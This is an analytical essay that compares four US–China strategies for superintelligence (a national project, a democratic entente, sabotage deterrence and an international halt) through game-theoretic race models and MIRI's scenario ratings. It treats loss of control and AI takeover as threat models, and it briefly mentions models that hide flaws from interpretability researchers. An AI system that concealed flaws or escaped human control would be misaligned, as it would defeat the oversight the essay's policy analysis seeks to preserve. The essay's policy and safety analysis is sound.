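A smaller prize also makes pausing easier. The prize would be smaller if a defeated country kept its nuclear deterrent or shared in the winner's technology. If W is 0.7, so that the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because racing then improves a country's odds of winning by less. With W back at 1 and σ at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2. In the formula, σ measures how unpredictable the winner is, because somebody always wins, although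 Roussel and colleagues describe it partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

The results are also sensitive to the 15% risk. In the model, this number sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, though taking more risk need not make a project faster. If the speed gain is held fixed, lowering the risk to 5% raises the thresholds to about 6.8 and 32. With the same speed gain and a 50% risk, both states would join a pause even if loss of control were no worse than defeat, and would pause alone once C passed about 0.7.

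### A leader and a follower

A lead affects the two states in opposite ways. These are the thresholds for W = 1 and σ = 0.1, with a negative threshold shown as "any C":

| Δ | Leader joins a pause | Leader pauses alone | Follower joins a pause | Follower pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any C | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

At Δ = 0.2 and C = 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader would win 88% of the time if both raced and still wins 62% of the time if it pauses, so it gives up relatively little by choosing safety. The leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning by racing from 12% to 38%. The follower has little to lose by taking the risk, since it would probably be defeated anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

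This supports part of Amodei's buffer argument, that a lead lets democracies take more care. The leader's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe even though the follower keeps racing. If both raced, the chance of catastrophe would be 15%. If only the follower races, catastrophe occurs only if the follower wins and then loses control, and the chance of that is 38% × 15%, or about 6%. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1%. But a 38% chance of defeat is far from the comfortable victory Amodei wants, and the model gives no way to convert a seven-month lead into a value of Δ.

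A larger lead can either prevent a mutual pause or guarantee one. Suppose chip controls widen the gap from 0 to 0.2. If C is 2, two level rivals could have paused together, but now the follower will race whatever the leader does. If C is 5, level rivals would have needed to trust each other to pause, but now the leader will pause whatever the follower does, and the follower's best reply is to pause too. So chip controls help bring about a mutual pause only if the country they hold back is already very afraid of losing control.

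### Where the four strategies fall

Aschenbrenner's argument for a national project assumes that the winner gains a large advantage and that the race is close. For racing to be the only stable outcome at the model's 15% risk, he must also believe that loss of control is less than 2.6 times as bad as a Chinese victory. He never gives such a figure, but his fear of a permanent worldwide dictatorship suggests that he might accept it. If he thought extinction was five times as bad as that dictatorship, the same premises would put the United States and China in a trust game.

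Amodei's coalition is closest to the case where the leader pauses while the follower races. He expects autocracies to keep going, which in the model means that their C is below the follower's threshold or that they see much less danger in racing. Tegmark hopes each country will ban uncontrollable AI out of self-interest, which requires each government's C to be above its threshold for pausing alone.

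A pause requires both governments to be worried enough. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C, but the thresholds also apply when the values differ. If two evenly matched rivals had C = 4 and C = 1, the less worried one would always race, and the more worried one would then do better by racing too.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing polls, open letters from researchers, the international AI safety summits and the creation of government safety institutes. Much of this evidence is American or British, so it shows little about how Chinese leaders would compare loss of control with defeat. A government may also found a safety institute because it thinks disaster has become more likely (a change in s in the model), not because it thinks disaster would be worse.

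### When nobody builds superintelligence

The model is hard to apply to MIRI's proposal, mainly because even if both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence and no risk of losing control. "Pausing" in the model therefore means careful development, with care that always works. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any available amount of care would work, and a halt is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

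Suppose instead that a state which halts gives up all chance of winning, so a rival that races is certain to win. Joining the race would improve the state's payoff by P × sW, which is positive whatever the value of C. The risk of losing control doesn't affect the comparison because it is 15% whoever wins. Halting alone is therefore never the best reply to a rival that races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches the bleaker conclusion that the fear of coming second can make players race regardless of how large a shared catastrophe would be.

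A halt can still be stable if both sides observe it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, finds that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game once the risk of losing control is too high for a country to gain by racing against a rival that has halted. As in the 10% argument for a halt, that threshold depends on how bad losing control is compared with how good victory is. If losing control is 99 times as bad as victory is good, a 1% risk is enough. The essay uses this to answer Hunter Ash, who argued that the risk would need to be well above 50% because a country cannot retaliate once its rival has turned on a superintelligence. A threshold of 50% or more is correct only if losing control is no worse than victory is good.

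How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect where the trust game begins, because a country whose rival has halted can't lose. But it does affect how much trust a country needs. The essay assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. On that assumption, if loss of control is nine times as bad as victory is good and the risk of it is 15%, halting is the better choice only if a government is at least 63% sure that its rival will halt too. If losing were worse, the government would have to be surer. Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret is therefore a good argument for inspections, but it doesn't show that a halt is impossible.

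### Adding the threat of sabotage

Roussel and colleagues leave out sabotage, so their model cannot represent MAIM. A simple extension can. Let R be a state's payoff from racing undisturbed, V its payoff from pausing and S its payoff if its project is sabotaged. Let q be the chance that a rival notices the race in time and disables the project, and k the further cost to the racing state if the conflict then escalates. The state is better off pausing when

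(1 − q)R + q(S − k) < V,

which rearranges to

q > (R − V) / (R − S + k).

Return to two level rivals with C = 1, where each would be tempted to break a mutual pause. Racing alone pays 0.57 and pausing pays 0.50. If successful sabotage puts the racer out of the contest and its rival goes on to win safely, S is 0. With no cost of escalation, the threat deters racing when q is above

(0.57 − 0.50) / 0.57 ≈ 13%.

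An escalation cost of 0.5 would lower this to about 7%. So even an unreliable threat could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stable pause, because racing offers only a small gain over pausing.

The threat has to be much more reliable if sabotage only delays the project. Suppose it sets the racer back by 0.15, which cancels the boost from racing. The racer would still win half the time, S would be 0.35, and q would have to exceed 33%. If spies had a 50% chance of noticing the project and an attack then had a 50% chance of working, q would be 25%. That would deter a state that expected to lose its project for good, but not one that expected only a delay.

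Deterrence is also harder for a state that is itself racing. Its rival then chooses between 0.28 from a mutual race and 0.06 from pausing alone. If sabotage knocks the rival out, the saboteur wins, with a 15% chance of losing control, so S is −0.15. Without escalation costs, q would have to be above 51% to deter the rival. In this example, sabotage is much better at protecting a mutual pause than at forcing one country to stop while the other continues.

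The threat must also be credible, meaning that the saboteur would prefer to carry it out when the time came. Let m be the expected cost to the saboteur of retaliation and escalation. It will attack only if

q × (its payoff if sabotage works − its payoff if the race goes on) > m.

In the first example, a state that keeps its side of the pause gets 0.06 if the other side's race continues and 1 if it stops the race and wins safely. At q = 13%, the expected gain from an attack is 0.13 × 0.94, or about 0.12. A government would therefore not attack if its expected loss from doing so exceeded about an eighth of the difference between victory and defeat. This is a problem for MAIM, because a small chance of success may be enough to frighten the racer but makes the threat hard to believe. A greater danger of war raises k, which helps deterrence, but it usually raises m as well.

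States might also sabotage each other without deterring anything. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players whose economies would both grow fastest if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the stable outcome. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment. In Root's model sabotage is attractive in itself, whereas the deterrence inequality above assumes that a state that pauses will be left alone. MAIM therefore works only if states believe both that racing will provoke sabotage and that pausing will prevent it.

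### Earlier models of the race

The model by Roussel and colleagues is based on one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In the earlier model, any number of teams compete, and each can choose any level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Each team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins without one, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

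If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60%. These risks are far above 15% because teams can keep cutting safety until almost none is left. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, which corresponds to C = 0 in the newer model. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than defeat should therefore expect more caution than Armstrong and colleagues do.

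More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster, and so does more information. *Racing to the Precipice* gives formulas for this risk. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities can differ by up to 2 and whose safety can differ by up to 1, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. With five teams and public information, it is 67%. Teams that know they are close in capability have a reason to reduce safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that information can also lower the risk, because rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less.

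This complicates the case for inspections, but the danger comes from knowing how capable a rival is. In a trust game, each side needs to know whether its rival has paused. Inspections could provide that information with less danger if they confirmed a pause without revealing how advanced a project was.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, have a simpler model. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. Let x be the chance that a country which doesn't accelerate still beats one that does. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

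(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust game when c is larger. Using the 18% chance that a pausing state has against a level rival in the newer model, with A = 1 and B = 0, the dividing line is c = 0.32. That is also the expected harm from racing alone at C = 1.6 (0.82 × 0.15 × 2.6), so the two models agree about where the prisoner's dilemma ends.

The two versions differ when the danger is extreme. In RAND's version, a country that slows down while its rival accelerates still suffers the full harm, c, so both countries may accelerate however large c is. In the version by Roussel and colleagues, the careful country might still win, which makes the world a little safer and can justify pausing alone. For readers who doubt that a careful country could beat a reckless one, RAND's version is the better guide to extreme danger.

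### Choices made more than once

Because real governments can change course as AI develops, Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in successive rounds. Each round has a fixed chance that AGI arrives and ends the game, and until then countries also earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose the temptation to race for AGI, after subtracting the shared cost, is worth 0.1. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, cautious countries must earn at least 0.1 more per round than they would by cheating for cooperation to hold. If the chance is 10%, 0.011 more is enough. Cooperation is therefore easier when AGI is further off. But the faster developer will often have better products to sell, and caution would then earn less than cheating.

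Two countries can also agree that if one accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat can sustain restraint as long as both countries do better by being careful together than by rushing together. The threat works only if they can detect cheating, and it weakens as AGI approaches because there are fewer future rewards to lose.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a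 rate β. If the risk beyond the safe limit is a constant λ, racing is the only stable outcome when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and it is no longer stable when λ is above (1 − g)α. Between those values, the firms can stably either race or pace themselves, as in a trust game.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at nine-tenths of that speed. A risk of 0.3 would lead to racing in the first case and to pacing in the second. Faster safety research helps because a firm that stays within the safe speed gives up less growth. Governments can therefore encourage restraint by speeding up safety research, without first changing how their rivals feel about defeat.

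In this model, once AI reaches the safe limit, the leader slows to the speed of safety research while the follower races until it catches up. Both then go at the safe speed. The follower's racing adds no danger because only the most advanced AI creates risk. A leader can therefore make a lasting pause possible by letting its rival catch up, which is the opposite of what Amodei wants from chip controls. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

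But faster detection is not always enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can't restart once they stop and that suspect their rival might never stop. Firms with little trust in each other race until disaster, while those with moderate trust may either do the same or stop at once. If each firm can quickly see what the other has done, it may wait for its rival to stop first, so faster monitoring can destroy an agreement to stop early, though even faster monitoring can restore it.

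## Where the four positions disagree, premise by premise

The table below compares the four positions on ten premises. A position "needs it true" if its recommendation no longer follows without the premise, and "needs it false" if its recommendation requires the opposite. "Implied" means supporters rely on the premise without stating it.

| Premise | National project | Entente | Deterrence | Halt |
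|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may arrive within years | Needs it true | Needs it true | Does not depend on it | Needs it true |
| Its first owner could gain a decisive advantage | Needs it true | Needs it true | Does not depend on it | Does not depend on it |
| One's own side can stay ahead | Needs it true | Needs it true | Does not depend on it | Does not depend on it |
| A lead of months or a few years allows enough care to make it acceptably safe | Needs it true | Needs it true (implied) | Does not depend on it | Needs it false |
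| Only a government is fit to build it | Needs it true | Needs it false (implied) | Does not depend on it | Does not depend on it |
| The winners will not abuse their power | Needs it true (implied) | Needs it true | Does not depend on it | Does not depend on it |
| The United States and China will agree to stop without first threatening each other | Needs it false | Needs it false | Needs it false | Needs it true |
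| Outsiders can tell what a rival's AI projects are doing | Does not depend on it | Does not depend on it | Needs it true | Needs it true |
| States can and will disable a rival's project | Needs it false (implied) | Needs it false (implied) | Needs it true | Needs it true |
| Defeat would be worse than the remaining risk of losing control | Needs it true (implied) | Needs it true (implied) | Does not depend on it | Needs it false (implied) |

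The national project and the entente differ in only one row, on who should build superintelligence. The row on agreement is the only one where the halt differs from all three other positions. Deterrence seems to need the fewest premises, partly because the table removes them one at a time, and the argument still works if rivals have only one of their two motives for sabotage. Having fewer premises also doesn't necessarily make an argument stronger, because one doubtful premise can weaken it more than several safe ones.

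### Who should control the AI

A supporter of the national project who decided that private companies could safely hold superintelligence would have little reason to reject the entente. Barnett and Scher find the two plans similar enough to base a single scenario on both.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear a handful of people commanding an unbeatable AI, but they disagree about which handful is more dangerous. In "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive in charge of superintelligence to Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He adds that the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. Amodei ranks AI companies only fourth among those who might seize power with AI, two places below democracies, because companies have the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. If he swapped companies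 and democracies in that ranking, he would be close to Aschenbrenner's conclusion in favor of a national project.

Evidence about company security and the speed of takeoff could also change Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's position. A company that could withstand Chinese espionage would remove one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project. He accepts that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly, so a slower takeoff would bring him closer to Amodei's position, even if his values stayed the same. Outsiders can test a company's security and measure the pace of AI research, so this may be the easiest disagreement to narrow.

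### Careful building or a halt

If Amodei came to think misalignment was probable, he would have a reason to stop Anthropic's AI development. But he would still expect autocracies to continue theirs, so he would have no reason to expect a treaty to work. He might well turn to sabotage instead.

He would move further if he changed his mind about enforcement. If inspectors could enforce a stop, a mutual pause would reduce both of the dangers he fears. At a 10% risk, the earlier formula implies that he should then accept a pause unless he thought victory was more than one-ninth as good as extinction is bad. Whether he should accept a pause lasting decades would depend on how much time alignment needed.

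The gap between the entente and a halt is smaller for some supporters of a halt. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. Amodei asked in September for an extra year or two. Scher and colleagues would not end the halt as soon as the news about alignment improved, because they think leaders would still need years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. They also concede that a halt might start to fail. Leaders would then have to weigh the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence against the risk of building it themselves. At that point, someone who supports a halt because of a 10% risk could join the entente, but Yudkowsky and Soares could not, because they expect careful developers to lose control too.

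The two camps also disagree about what to do before the evidence is clear. Amodei wants limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger, partly because strict rules burden people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. Scher and colleagues want strict limits before that evidence arrives. Amodei gives them some support in his own essay, where he warns that some flaws in training may become evident only when it is too late, and that such flaws are especially likely as AI becomes more powerful than people. His best reply is that researchers are learning to look inside models and might find a flaw before the model acts on it. His case for waiting would be much stronger if they could show that this works on models that are trying to hide something.

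Evidence about China is harder to get. NIPP (2026), an American national-security think tank, argues that Beijing favors arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. It expects that Americans would mostly obey the rules and that the Communist Party would make sure its own side did not, and it compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War. This is a good objection to a treaty that leaves each government to police itself, but a weaker one to MIRI's agreement, which relies on inspections because neither side trusts the other. For anyone who shares NIPP's view, only successful inspections could be evidence of reciprocity, so Chinese proposals for cooperation, or even a Chinese signature, will not reassure them.

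### Threats before or after an agreement

Supporters of deterrence and supporters of a halt disagree about whether governments would negotiate before they had frightened each other. If supporters of deterrence became convinced that governments would, they could support a halt immediately. A supporter of a halt who gave up on early negotiations might accept deterrence as a way to bring about later ones.

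The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues already includes much of what a halt would need. They want to stabilize the sabotage standoff with verification and "joint off-switches" as well as spying and sabotage. Barnett and Scher use a similar term, Off Switch, for the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. They think a sabotage standoff might require so much cooperation that it would eventually look like a halt.

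Hendrycks and colleagues disagree more deeply with MIRI about what should happen next. They do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that economic growth and better relations will allow a slow intelligence recursion under international supervision, with the benefits shared by negotiation. They agree with MIRI that a rushed recursion is dangerous, and consider loss of control in one "highly likely and the default". But they deny that control is a technical puzzle that researchers can solve in advance. They compare it to keeping a large institution true to its mission, where the safeguards have to change along with what they control.

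Barnett and Scher want the halt to last until researchers have robust solutions. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that only experience with more capable AI can provide those solutions, MIRI could wait forever. If MIRI is right, the supervisors of a slow recursion would be learning from a system they might not be able to stop, and Hendrycks and colleagues say there may be only one chance. So a person could agree with them about sabotage, treaties and China, and still side with MIRI because of this question.

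### Whether rivals would stop the leader

If supporters of the national project expected China to disable it, they would have to give up the race or find a way to protect the project. Aschenbrenner already plans for sabotage and attack, so he disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues more about whether China would succeed than about whether it would try.

Delaney's first two guesses together imply a 42% chance of Chinese sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. Such a delay would use up most of a seven-month lead. Delaney points out that China is most likely to intervene if takeoff lasts months to years. A faster takeoff might catch China by surprise, and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. A supporter of the race who wants to avoid sabotage should therefore hope for a very fast takeoff, but that would leave the least time for alignment.

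The United States could instead try to give China less reason to attack. Delaney suggests that it could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a successor AI without this safeguard. If China could confirm that the safeguard worked, it would have less reason to fear domination. But it would still have reason to fear that the United States would lose control of the AI, and Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits on itself.

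Sabotage could also help a national project, because the United States could use it against China. Someone might accept that AI projects are easy to disable and still conclude that America should protect its own datacenters while threatening China's, because this vulnerability favors restraint only if the leading country cannot escape it.

Entente and deterrence also disagree about whether a superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think none would. If Amodei agreed, he would have to expect China to attack before his coalition had finished its careful work.

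The national project and the global halt seem furthest apart, but the first could give way to the second if American and Chinese leaders were both sure that superintelligence would be powerful and uncontrollable. In Situational Awareness' *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that governments alarmed enough to take safety seriously would also realize that military predominance was at stake, and would therefore race. This is plausible if they think superintelligence is powerful and controllable, but if they were sure it was uncontrollable, they would see no predominance to win and nothing to gain from breaking a treaty. An American president who held this belief alone would still face a Chinese project.

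### Disagreements that are smaller than they look

All four camps expect AI to be strategically decisive, though they describe the advantage differently. The LessWrong essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" alongside Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military" advantage. It also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Amodei's phrase is weaker than Bostrom's, because a coalition could have robust superiority without being able to defeat a nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI itself to end up with the decisive advantage. Still, none of these writers thinks a country could safely ignore superintelligence.

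All four also want to slow down at some point. Aschenbrenner would consider a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion if the United States had a large enough lead. Amodei wants a year or two, Hendrycks and colleagues want a slow, supervised recursion, and MIRI is prepared to wait decades. They disagree about how long to slow down and whether a country has to be ahead before it does.

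All four plans also end with somebody limiting what others may do with AI. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to enforce nonproliferation and to be ready to shut down rogue superintelligences that come out of other countries' careless projects. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. Under deterrence, the great powers would restrain each other, while under MIRI's agreement they would jointly restrain everyone. An objection to global enforcement as such therefore applies to all four plans. They disagree about who should do the enforcing and whether the enforcers need superintelligence first.

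Deterrence and the halt overlap especially closely in practice, because both require governments to know what their rivals are building. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could read a project's code on site and report only whether it complied, without revealing any secrets. MIRI would begin by counting chips and measuring how they are used. Both strategies could use either method.

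A national project and a sabotage standoff both call for "security", but they need conflicting levels of it. A national project needs to keep out the best foreign spies, while Barnett and Scher point out that a sabotage standoff requires security strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere.

### How much risk is acceptable

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders would accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Even a 10% risk is more than 33,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic test. If two countries each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%.

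Under the earlier inequality, racing is the better bet if p is smaller than D / L. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 10% to avoid defeat therefore thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as defeat, while someone who would accept only three in a million thinks it would be about 330,000 times as bad.

But Compton may not have valued human survival 33,000 times as highly as a leader who accepts 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues place the exchange after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when waiting was much less dangerous than it would have been in a race with Hitler, so D in the formula was small. A leader who feared extinction just as much might accept a much larger risk if a dangerous rival were about to win. This supports their broader argument that states need to reduce the pressure of competition before they can safely be careful.

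The physicists could also calculate the risk they were worried about, and they found it was below Compton's limit. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence nearly as precisely. Hendrycks and colleagues want the world's tolerance for risk to stay near Compton's figure, but if governments applied it literally, they could not begin even a slow, supervised recursion until the science of AI safety had improved enormously, which would amount to a halt. MIRI's team needs a much less demanding standard, since it only has to persuade people that a 10% risk is too high.

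People with identical forecasts can still choose differently. Suppose two American officials agree on these invented probabilities:

| Outcome | If the United States races | If it negotiates a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is safe and China does not dominate | 70% | 56% |
| China dominates | 20% | 40% |
| Nobody keeps control | 10% | 4% |

Two officials could agree that racing carries a 20% chance of Chinese domination and a 10% chance of losing control of AI, and that a slowdown carries chances of 40% and 4%, yet choose different strategies. If Chinese domination counts as a loss of 1 and the first official thinks losing control would be twice as bad, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.40 for racing and 0.4 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.48 for a slowdown, so this official races. The second official thinks losing control would be ten times as bad, which makes the expected losses 1.2 for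 racing and 0.8 for a slowdown, so this official negotiates. The two choices are equally good when losing control is about 3.3 times as bad as Chinese domination. Better intelligence about China would not resolve the disagreement unless it changed the probabilities a good deal.

The officials might still disagree partly over a question of fact, whether people could ever escape a dictatorship that had superintelligence. Aschenbrenner fears that they could not. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive extreme concentrations of power, and regard losing control to AI as more irreversible. Someone who expects the dictatorship to eventually fall has good reason to consider extinction far worse. But two people who both expected it to last forever could still disagree about whether permanent tyranny was better than extinction, and no forecast would resolve that disagreement.

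A choice about deterrence involves a third outcome, nuclear war, so the ratio between the risks of domination and lost control is not enough to settle it. An official who supports deterrence also has to decide how much risk of war to accept in order to reduce those two risks.

### How MIRI's researchers score the strategies

In a 2025 report for MIRI, Barnett and Scher compared four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI and eventually use them. The US National Project covers plans like Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's, and Threat of Sabotage resembles MAIM. In Light-Touch, the government mostly leaves AI companies alone. Barnett and Scher rated each scenario for four dangers, including "bad lock-in", where harmful values or conditions such as a global dictatorship become permanent.

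| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Two supporters of a halt made these judgments, and they say the ratings follow mainly from their general descriptions of the scenarios. The halt does at least as well as every other scenario in every column, so a reader who accepted the ratings would prefer it however they weighed the dangers. The officials' disagreement about values could not arise under these ratings.

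The table gets this result partly because its ratings are for a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among a halt's disadvantages, but neither affects the ratings. If some countries secretly broke the halt, the risk of losing control might not be low. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would make this objection, and Hendrycks and colleagues would make it about a voluntary moratorium.

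Aschenbrenner would also dispute the high rating for loss of control under a national project, since he thinks a good lead would give researchers time to solve alignment. On lock-in, he could point out that he wants democratic allies in the project partly as a check on how the United States uses its power. He would find the rating for war harder to dispute, because he expects an extremely tense period. Amodei would probably object to being placed in this row. He thinks that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and he proposes limits on governments that a centralized project might lack.

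Hendrycks and colleagues would accept most of the row on the national project, since they consider extreme escalation its typical outcome. They would dispute the high rating for war under the threat of sabotage because their plan includes measures to keep any conflict limited. They could also ask why the halt has a low rating for war when it also relies on attacking projects as a last resort. Barnett and Scher could reply that agreed rules and better information would make such attacks rarer and easier to interpret. Their reply is reasonable if the great powers join and stay, but if one of them refused, the halt would look much more like the sabotage scenario.

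Supporters of defensive acceleration would dispute the ratings for Light-Touch, especially its high rating for misuse. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

Barnett and Scher also published a list of assumptions that readers might reject, and said that their predictions and plans would change if these turned out to be substantially wrong. The other three camps share several of them:

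- AI can eventually exceed people at all intellectual work, with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.
- Dangerous systems will probably arrive within years or decades, and AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than ten years.
- The American government will come to take AI seriously, and China will respond to what America does.

The four camps dispute other assumptions on the list. Barnett and Scher assume that a long halt is politically possible and that inspectors can enforce it. They also assume that alignment is hard, and that a Chinese victory would be about as bad as an American one because neither country would control the result. They assume a national project could achieve a decisive advantage, but not easily. They also assume that the United States might try for such an advantage and that China might threaten war in response, which is close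 to what Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

The list doesn't cover how bad Chinese domination would be compared with extinction, or how much risk of extinction a government may accept. Barnett and Scher hardly need to address these questions, because they expect superintelligence to escape control whoever builds it, and if they are right, almost nobody's values would favor a race. For a reader who puts the risk at 10%, this is probably the list's most important omission.
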